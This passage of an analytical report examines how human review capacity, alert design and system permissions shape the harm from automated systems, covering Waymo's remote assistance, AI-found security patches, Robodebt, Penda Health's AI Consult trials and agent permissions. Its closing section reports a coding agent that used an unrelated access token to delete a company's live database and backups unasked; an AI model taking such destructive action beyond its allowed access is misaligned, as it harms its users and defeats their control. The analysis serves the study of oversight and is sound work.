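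Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation procedure "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment" and was now adapting it to its current scale. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The agents answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and the car's software can use or reject their advice.

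Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't give the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the numbers below are invented. Seventy agents each take a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 70 a minute. On a normal day, 800 cars each send a request every 32 minutes, for a total of 25 a minute. That uses 36% of the agents' capacity, and a car almost always gets an answer at once. If the requests are independent, it will be extremely rare for more than 50 to arrive in the same minute. The company seems to have nearly three times the staff it needs.

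A blackout causes all the cars to send requests for the same reason. If each now sends one every five minutes, 160 arrive each minute, and the queue starts to grow by 90 a minute. The growth then slows, because a car waiting for an answer sends no further requests. The queue levels off when 350 cars are still moving, since they send 70 requests a minute (350 ÷ 5), which is as many as the agents can answer. The other 450 are standing still, 70 of them with an agent and 380 in the queue, where each waits about five and a half minutes (380 ÷ 70). The agents' figures would show a stable queue and a steady flow of answers, even though more than half of the cars were stopped in the street.

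With the same numbers, a procedure can cope with small outages and then fail in a large one. If the blackout affected only 200 of the 800 cars, those cars would send 40 requests a minute and the rest about 19. The total of about 59 is within capacity, so a company that had been through several such outages would have had no warning.

Adding staff would be expensive, because answering 160 requests a minute would take more than 160 agents, who would be busy less than 16% of the time on a normal day. It is cheaper to reduce the number of requests. If each car sent one every 12 minutes during a blackout, 800 cars would send 67 a minute, just within the capacity of 70 agents. Waymo did this by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". This removes some human checks. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents had been correcting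 a car's choice rather than confirming it, and Waymo gives no figure for that either in its account.

The order in which agents answer also matters. Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, noticed in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others. He points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's systems treat each car separately. An answer to a car stuck behind another is wasted. In the invented example, if a quarter of the answers go to blocked cars, the agents free about 52 cars a minute instead of 70, and the number standing still rises from 450 to about 540. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith speculated that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could cause much longer delays than the shortage of staff alone.

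Smith also questions how to classify such a car. Engineers grade automated driving by level, and a level 4 car must be able to reach a safe condition without a person's help. If a car waits for an answer by stopping in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, Smith thinks it arguably belongs at level 3. When cars can't always park themselves safely, a long queue for answers is a hazard to everyone on the road rather than an inconvenience.

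### How often cars need help

An outsider would need to know how often a company's vehicles request help to estimate its oversight workload. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven US companies in 2026, found that all seven refused to say. Aurora, a truck company, replied only that the frequency "varies" (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that its rate was constantly changing and that companies' figures were not comparable and could mislead.

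A city that wants to know whether a company could cope with a blackout needs that company's normal request rate, its rate in past emergencies and the number of agents on duty. May Mobility has a point that rates are hard to compare between companies, since one may count a quick confirmation as a request and another may not, but the city doesn't need to compare them. Without the request rate, Waymo's published figures don't show how busy its agents are. Its 400,000 rides a week amount to about 2,400 an hour, or 34 for each of the 70 agents. If one ride in ten needed a one-minute answer, the agents would be busy about 6% of the time. If every ride needed one, they would be busy 57% of the time on average, and a busy evening could bring them close to full load.

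Markey's report devotes more space to the delay on the connection between car and agent, which the companies said averaged between 100 and about 300 milliseconds one way. A delay that long could matter if an agent sees a slightly outdated picture of a moving child, but it is tiny compared with the minutes a car may spend in a queue. The report also recounts a finding by US accident investigators that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car incorrect information. The finding shows that a prompt answer can be wrong and that a car's ability to reject bad advice doesn't always protect it, though it doesn't show that the agent was hurrying.

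Aurora says that if nobody answers, its trucks carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. If that works reliably, a blackout would delay Aurora's deliveries rather than block junctions. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the industry's remote assistance.

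### Rushed patches in November 2026

When cases can't wait, reviewers can keep up only by spending less time on each. Many software teams were in this position in 2026, after AI models became very good at finding security flaws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Each fix, or patch, changes working software and may break something that depends on it, so a careful team tests a patch before installing it everywhere. But the known flaw stays open during testing, and attackers have similar AI tools.

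A hypothetical team normally receives 100 patches a week, of which 2% would cause an outage. It spends an hour reviewing each one and catches 90% of the faulty ones. The volume then rises to 800 patches a week.

| | Normal week | Surge, same care | Surge, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches received | 100 | 800 | 800 |
| Time spent on each | 60 minutes | 60 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| Patches installed | 100 | 100 | 800 |
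| Faulty patches caught | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Outages caused | 0.2 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Patches left waiting | 0 | 700 | 0 |

If the team hurries, outages rise from one every five weeks to eight a week. The higher volume increases them eightfold, and the lower catch rate increases them another fivefold. If the team takes as much care as before, outages stay rare, but after four weeks it has 2,800 open flaws, or 28 weeks' work. The better choice depends on how likely an attacker is to use one of the open flaws.

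Something like this may have happened in the week of 16 November 2026, when JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo had outages and NSANet, the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA), went down. A spokesperson for the team of Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, linked both the NSA and the bank outages to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI had found (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). The *Washington Sun* reported the same explanation. According to Stanciuc, the newspaper relied on three unnamed people familiar with private briefings that bank executives and the NSA had given members of Congress.

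The sources thought the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official quoted in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) described organisations pushing through many patches at once, "more than the system was designed for". The evidence for the banks became stronger on 24 November, when Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, publicly blamed recent banking glitches on real-time AI cybersecurity patching (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan is in a position to know, though a bank may also prefer this explanation to one involving ordinary carelessness.

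The evidence about the NSA is weaker. The NSA attributed the outage to "scheduled routine maintenance" and did not mention AI. *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the outage might be linked to a series of software upgrades. Both descriptions fit a rushed patch, but they also fit an upgrade unrelated to security. None of these accounts identifies the patch that failed or explains why testing missed it.

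Other failures in the same period had different causes. On 12 November, Microsoft's online office services went down worldwide for about a day, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours. Roda, in *When nobody checks the work*, notes that neither failure has been linked to AI. Microsoft traced its outage to a fault from an earlier network upgrade, which did no harm until another change exposed it. At the FAA, a router began to flood other routers with traffic while a contractor was replacing it. The backup system ran on the same network, so it offered no protection.

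These two failures make it risky to infer a cause from timing alone. Large organisations change their systems constantly, and some changes fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that the week's failures were separate and had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). This doesn't necessarily contradict the banks' account. Two banks can install different patches that fail for different technical reasons, and both can have rushed their testing because the same surge of AI-found flaws left them short of time.

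People in the field disagree about what went wrong. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told *Fortune* that it was a failure of implementation. The person approving a patch sees the AI's recommendation but not the other systems the patch will affect. If Shah is right, adding reviewers would help only a little, because they would all lack the same information. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance puts more weight on volume. He says staff don't always have time to test every update fully while attackers can exploit known flaws. Bank of America had already brought in 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to fix flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

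Steinhauer regards the disruption as a necessary phase. He expects the number of newly found flaws to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems, though he describes this decline as a hope. A decline is plausible if old software contains a limited stock of flaws that AI can find. The surge would then end, and a team that had fallen behind could catch up. But if stronger models keep finding subtler flaws, or if companies keep writing flawed software, the workload may stay high for years. Steinhauer compares the work to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. However, engineers announce a bridge closure in advance and arrange a diversion, whereas the banks' customers had no warning.

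### The backlog of flaws found by AI

Before a software team can rush out a patch, somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, and flaws wait in a separate queue for that check. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses its models to examine open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and records its progress in a public ledger.

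Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Findings by the AI | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Left after removing duplicates and withdrawn findings | 5,276 |
| Of those, reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Of those, not yet reported | 193 |
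| Of those, marked fixed | 217 |

The analysis comes from the security firm VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that between 8 September and 2 November total findings rose by 11,813, while those marked as fixed rose by only 15. VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its count of fixes is also low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared it with Anthropic's own dashboard, which lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including some whose maintainers never replied to the report. Even so, 629 is less than 2% of all findings. Many of the rest may not be real flaws, since Anthropic (2026) counts every distinct crash or hypothesis its model produces as a candidate before anybody has checked it.

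Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that in about six months, the company's models found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities and people reviewed approximately 6,000. Candidates were therefore arriving almost five times as fast as people were reviewing them. If the models had stopped then, reviewing the remaining candidates, roughly 23,000, would have taken nearly two more years at the same pace. Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

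Anthropic responded by letting software projects choose, through its *OSS Scanner*, to receive reports as soon as the model produces them, without waiting for human review. Anthropic intends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. By 8 October it had sent almost 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who had asked for them. This can speed up repairs where the maintainers have time, but they must now separate real flaws from false ones themselves.

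Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had made public, he had judged 19 not to be security flaws and six to be minor ones, and he had yet to assess nine. He had therefore rejected 76% of the 25 reports he had decided on, and had to check about four for each real flaw. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of its checked findings are genuine, but Cornelißen explains that this figure covers only 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed, and that it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Results from one project don't disprove that figure, but it is a poor guide to what a maintainer should expect from unreviewed reports.

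Sorting reports by urgency helps only if the ratings are reliable. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude, Anthropic's model, rated 91.5% of flaws as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nine in ten reports are marked urgent, handling the urgent ones first hardly shortens the queue. In October, curl instead reduced the demand by requiring people to post low- and medium-severity reports publicly rather than send them to the project privately.

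### Robodebt and the removal of officers' checks

An organisation can also keep up with its workload by no longer checking results. Australia did this with Robodebt, a scheme for recovering welfare payments that ran from 2015 to 2019. Robodebt applied a simple, fixed rule to tax records and did not use a learned model. It is relevant to AI because the government removed officers' checks on the rule's results in order to handle more cases. A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes investigated the scheme and reported in July 2023.

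Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt divided the total evenly over the fortnights in the period, a method known as income averaging. In an example with simplified benefit rules, a student is unemployed for 13 fortnights and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the next 13. While unemployed, the student correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight, which would fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $200.

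| | While unemployed | While working |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Income after averaging $26,000 over the year | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit received per fortnight | $600 | $0 |
| Benefit due, using averaged income | $200 | No claim made |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $400 | $0 |

Over 13 fortnights, averaging produces a debt of $5,200 for a student who owes nothing. The method is accurate for someone who earns the same amount all year. Many people claim unemployment benefit because their income has changed, so the method was least accurate for the people the government applied it to.

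Income averaging existed before Robodebt, but officers had other ways to establish the facts. An officer would look at the discrepancy between the tax record and the income a person had reported, ask the person about it and, if necessary, obtain payroll records from the employer. According to the Royal Commission's report, the Department of Human Services identified about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year but had the staff to examine only about 20,000, so it chose those that looked most serious. Examining all of them properly would have taken about 15 times as many officers.

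The department instead moved the work to the people under investigation. In 2016 it introduced an online system and sent them letters asking them to confirm or correct their income there. They might need payslips from several years earlier, or from an employer that no longer existed. If someone did not respond or could not supply the details, the system averaged their income and calculated a debt, and no officer first checked whether the result made sense. By late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 reviews a week, as many as it had previously completed in a year.

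Going from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 a week increased the volume roughly 50-fold. The number of wrong debts could grow by much more, because officers no longer caught errors before a debt went out. Suppose, using invented percentages, that averaging alone would give a wrong debt in 30% of cases, and that officers had caught 90% of those errors. At 20,000 cases a year, 600 wrong debts would go out each year. At 20,000 cases a week, with no officer checking them, 6,000 would go out each week, or about 520 times as many over a year. A department therefore can't judge such a change from its earlier error rate, which depended on the officers' checks.

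Some recipients found their records and corrected the figures, which served as a partial check. It worked best for those who had kept their payslips, understood the letter and had time to argue, and it did nothing for those who had moved and never received the letter. People who are ill or short of money are more likely to need welfare and less likely to manage all this.

The scheme's legal basis was also weak. The law required the government to use a person's actual fortnightly income, and government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not satisfy it. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, and it stopped relying on the method alone. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about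 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

Officers who asked an employer for payroll records would have established the actual fortnightly income in many cases, and would not have needed to average. Because the department had limited staff to do these checks, requiring them also limited how many people a bad rule could harm. Once the department dropped the checks, that number depended mainly on how many letters it could send. The checks would not have made averaging lawful, however, and senior officials ignored or concealed warnings that had nothing to do with workload.

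## How timing, alerts and training change what a model achieves

In the deployments described so far, people mostly checked a model's work, but Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, uses a model to check the work of its clinicians. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship and treats everything from coughs to chest pain. AI Consult, a tool in Penda's records software, sends the officer's notes to a language model, without the patient's name, and shows the reply on screen.

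Penda has built two versions of AI Consult, both using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The difference between them therefore comes mostly from when the advice arrives, what it looks like and what staff do with it.

### Advice on request

In version 1, introduced in February 2024, clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button and chose what kind. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) counted its use in 258,106 visits over eight months. The share of visits in which clinicians used it rose from 4% to 47%. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of about 60%, which may have been reached later.

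Even at 60% use, four visits in ten went unchecked. Some clinicians told Obong'o and colleagues that they used the tool only for complex or unclear cases. A clinician who is confident but wrong about a case that looks simple has no reason to click the button, so a tool that runs only on request misses errors the clinician doesn't suspect.

Good advice often had no effect either. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked version 1 for its fullest advice. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but in 62% the clinician changed nothing in response. In 362 visits, the clinician went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the model. By the researchers' count, clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial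 advice and 58% of the harmful advice.

That contrast may partly reflect how the panel counted. When Agweyu and colleagues looked again at the most serious harmful cases, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. A clinician who left the plan unchanged would be counted as following such advice, whereas following beneficial advice usually means changing the plan. Clinicians who ignored the tool altogether would therefore appear to follow its harmful advice more often than its beneficial advice.

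Penda's quality team had earlier audited 100 cases and found no unsafe advice, while the panel judged 7.8% of replies potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in a sample of 100 is less than 1 in 1,000. The two groups probably applied different standards, so deployers have reason not to rely on an internal audit alone.

### The faults that version 2 repaired

Version 2, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically, but the clinician still makes every decision. The software sends the notes to the model at several stages, from the first symptoms and vital signs to the treatment plan. A green tick means no concern. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, and the clinician can open or ignore the alert. A red pop-up means a serious concern, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

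Korom and colleagues describe how Penda decided when to run the model's checks. If the model reads the notes too early, it flags gaps that the clinician was about to fill. Penda first tried running the check when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician clicks out of a section of the record, so that the clinician can still change the plan before telling the patient.

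The software ran a check whenever a clinician left a section, which created a loop. If a red alert about the previous section appeared while a clinician was typing the examination notes, the software treated the click to acknowledge it as leaving the notes. It then sent the half-written text to the model, which flagged it as incomplete with another red alert. Acknowledging that alert started another check. Engineers found the fault in testing and stopped acknowledgements from triggering checks.

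Penda had to adjust AI Consult's alert threshold several times. The threshold is a set of written instructions and examples that define what counts as red, yellow or green, rather than a number like a sepsis alarm's. Early instructions produced red alerts whenever part of the patient's history was missing. The missing details were often relevant, but recording all of them would have changed how clinicians worked too much, so Penda made the instructions more lenient. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs because clinicians need those to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Later it also stopped the model from asking for tests its clinics don't offer. Even medically correct alerts are useless if nobody can act on them, and enough of these will cause alert fatigue.

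The first design of version 2 had only the red pop-ups. Penda added the yellow bell so that less serious problems could reach clinicians without interrupting them. It added the green tick because, when nothing appeared on the screen, clinicians couldn't tell whether the model had found no problem or was still working, so they waited in case an alert was coming.

After Penda introduced the tool in its clinics, staff who watched clinicians at work noticed that advice was arriving late. Each visit produced seven or eight replies on average, and the replies slowed as more clinicians called the model at once. Testing with a few users had not revealed the delay. A slow reply has the same effect as a late check, because the clinician has moved on. Penda rewrote the code and brought the average response time below three seconds. It also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models, which might have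 given better advice on hard cases but too late to use.

Korom and colleagues later compared the final colour of each check with independent doctors' ratings of the same visit.

| Final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours were clearly informative about diagnosis and treatment, but barely so about the choice of tests, where the error rate was about 30% under every colour. A third of the treatments given a green tick contained an error, so the tick is weak reassurance, and a clinician prone to automation bias might take it as approval.

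### The "left in red" rate

From 30 January 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, version 2 ran in shadow mode, so Penda could count the alerts they would have received.

Penda calculated a "left in red" rate to find out whether clinicians acted on red alerts. After acknowledging an alert, a clinician can change the notes or leave them. If the notes change, the model checks them again and may return yellow or green. A visit counts as left in red if the last check in any category was red.

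| "Left in red" rate | Clinicians who saw alerts | Clinicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| After repairs and coaching | 20% | 40% |

In the first month, clinicians who were shown the alerts did only slightly better than those who weren't, although Penda Health reviewed the alerts and thought them generally sound. That result alone doesn't show whether clinicians missed the alerts, closed them without reading them, or read them and disagreed. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) attributes much of the problem to clinicians not knowing how important red alerts were.

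The software was also at fault, because it did not always show red alerts in the first weeks. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that time. The model had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

In March, Penda began coaching its clinicians. Managers and respected colleagues explained the alerts using real cases from the clinics. Penda told each clinician their "left in red" rate and how it compared with others', which surprised many of them. It also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit. Some had been finishing them after the patient had gone to collect medicine, when even an instant alert would come too late.

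The rate among clinicians with alerts then fell to 20%. Penda had repaired the software at about the same time, so the drop can't be attributed to coaching alone. Coaching also didn't work for everyone, as the clinicians who ignored the most alerts got worse again towards the end.

Clinicians with alerts also received fewer of them over time. The share of their visits in which any first check was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% for clinicians without alerts. Those with alerts may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write notes in a way that avoided triggering alerts.

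The "left in red" rate measures agreement with the model, so it is useful for finding ignored alerts but risky as a target. A clinician can lower it by giving better care, writing fuller notes or following bad advice. In a later trial, doctors judged the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of 1,000 red alerts. Ranking staff by this rate would put them under a milder form of the pressure reported at naviHealth, where staff had a target tied to an algorithm's predictions.

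### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits in the study, although the two groups in their table add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors used the notes to rate a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 17% | 32% |
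| Choosing tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to just under 50%.

Penda used the same model throughout, so the larger reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors after February suggest that how it deployed the model mattered a great deal. The evidence is not conclusive. For treatment errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction in the first month, which overlaps with the later interval of a 7% to 18% reduction. The reduction in errors in choosing tests did not grow.

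OpenAI funded the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. The doctors didn't know which clinicians had the tool, which limits bias, but they could judge only what the notes contained. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, and by the end of the study those who used it typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for the others. A well-documented visit may get a better rating even if the treatment is the same. The doctors also agreed with each other only moderately better than chance on whether a visit contained an error.

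When GPT-4.1, rather than doctors, rated the notes, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because a language model had also guided how clinicians wrote the notes.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it, an increase of 26%. A clinician who had been busy 80% of the time without the tool would have no spare time left.

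### A trial that followed patients

Notes from a visit can't show whether the patient later recovered. Penda telephoned patients eight days after their visit, and fewer than four in ten answered. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial designed to measure patients' outcomes. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Between April and July 2025, the researchers enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 clinics.

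The cluster-randomised trial assigned 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without version 2 of the tool, so each officer's patients formed a cluster. Clinicians can apply what they learn from an alert to later patients, so switching the tool on and off between patients would have let it influence care in the comparison group too. Randomising by clinician makes the results less precise, because 90 patients of one clinician provide less information than 90 patients of 90 clinicians.

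The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), a difference that was not statistically significant. But the tool improved the notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record were about 70% higher with the tool. The researchers attributed no serious harm to the tool.

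More specific measures of care barely changed. Among patients with a fever, 79% received antibiotics without the tool and 76% with it. Clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition at similar rates in both groups. Some of these comparisons involved few patients and could have missed a modest improvement. Still, AI Consult may have improved the notes more than the treatment.

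Unlike Penda's earlier coaching, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Doctors who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated the advice in 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only 20% and partly in 57%. A trial that randomly assigned coaching as well as the tool could show how much benefit Penda loses when clinicians don't fully follow the advice.

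### How 2.2% against 2.0% became a 23% reduction

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported that treatment failures fell by 23%, though not significantly. This seems to contradict the raw results, in which failures were slightly more common with the tool.

The 23% comes from an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of other patients. They were 102 ÷ 4,591 with the tool and 94 ÷ 4,560 without it, which gives a raw odds ratio of 1.08, or 8% higher odds with the tool. The adjusted ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between clinics and between clinicians, and it relies much more than the raw ratio does on comparisons between patients at the same clinic.

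This matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool. At Pipeline, only 90 of 675 did. If failures are more common at the clinics where most patients had the tool, differences between clinics will make the tool look worse in the raw comparison. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result.

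| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter at each clinic, but failures look more common with it overall because most of the patients it was used for attended the clinic with the higher failure rate. This effect, called Simpson's paradox, probably explains most of the reversal in the real trial, where estimated results were better with the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics.

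The adjusted figure, 23% lower odds of failure, was the trial's main result and is the better estimate, but it is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Neither the raw percentages nor the adjusted figure shows whether the tool helped or harmed patients.

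### Why better care may not show in patients' health

Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from advice that clinicians may ignore. If the advice actually reduced failures by 23%, a trial of this size had only about a 30% chance of detecting the reduction.

Halving the difference a trial is meant to detect roughly quadruples the number of patients it needs. With its other assumptions unchanged, the trial would need between 40,000 and 50,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1.54%.

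Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. That number fits rarer events better than treatment failure. The paper puts the sample size at more than 100,000 for events such as hospitalisation and death, which affected 0.4% of patients without the tool and 0.3% with it. Detecting a 23% reduction from such a low rate would take roughly 140,000 patients, before allowing for clustering.

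AI Consult could improve care and still have little effect on these outcomes. A process measure records what staff did, such as whether they chose the right treatment, while an outcome measure records what happened to the patient. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up without treatment. A wrong prescription for a cold may be wasteful or cause side effects, but the cold will usually be gone within two weeks.

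A large improvement in process can produce almost no visible change in outcome. Suppose the tool prevents 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, as the 2025 ratings imply, and one error in 50 (an invented figure) would have led to a treatment failure within 14 days. The tool would then prevent between one and two failures per 1,000 patients, lowering the failure rate from 2% to about 1.86%. A trial would need more than 400,000 patients to detect that reliably.

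A trial's outcome measures can also miss a real benefit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his high heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Njeri said the boy would have gone home without the alert. If he had then recovered from the cold and stayed well for two weeks, a trial like this one might have recorded a success despite the missed defect.

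Some outcome measures even make worse care look better. Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who wanted an antibiotic may have been satisfied when they got one, whether or not they needed it.

A clinic might reasonably adopt AI Consult without proof that more patients recover. In the trial, the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower with the tool. The 4 cents excludes building the software, coaching staff and any extra time clinicians spend on each visit. The median consultation in the trial lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so visits in the 2025 study may have been longer partly because clinicians acted on more alerts.

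## How permissions and system links turn small errors into large losses

AI Consult could only show advice on a screen, so its errors had no effect unless a clinician acted on them. An agent's output can take effect directly. Suppose a model mistakenly writes a command that deletes a database. In a chat window, the command does nothing unless someone copies and runs it, but if software runs the model's commands automatically, the database is deleted.

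In the formula for expected harm, the error rate is the same in both cases, but the loss per uncaught error is very different. For example, a model that handles refunds for a shop might miss a decimal point and turn a $40.00 refund into $4,000.

| How the shop uses the output | Loss |
|---|---|
| A clerk reads it as a draft and corrects it | A minute of the clerk's time |
| Software pays refunds automatically but rejects any above $100 | A late refund |
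| Software pays any amount, and the shop notices while it can still recall the payment | Some staff time |
| Software pays any amount, and the shop can't recall it | $3,960 |
| The same, for 50 refunds an hour until somebody notices after six hours | $1,188,000 |

The loss from an error depends on what the software is allowed to access or modify, whether anyone can undo the action, and how soon someone notices. The organization using the software can change all of these without improving the model.

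### Nine seconds at PocketOS

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. PocketOS used Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model, and kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. The founder, Jer Crane, reported the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a single command had removed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

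| Link | What happened | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent met a login error in staging, a test copy of the software, and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume | Anthropic, with a model that asks first; Cursor or PocketOS, by requiring approval |
| Credential | The agent found an access token (a digital key) in an unrelated file | PocketOS, by not leaving it there; Cursor, by limiting which files the agent could read |
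| Authority | The token worked for PocketOS's whole Railway account | Railway, by making narrower tokens the obvious choice; PocketOS, by checking |
| Confirmation | Railway deleted the volume at once | Railway |
| Backups | The backups disappeared with the volume | Railway; PocketOS, by keeping a copy elsewhere |
| Recovery | Railway restored the data two days later | Railway, by responding faster |

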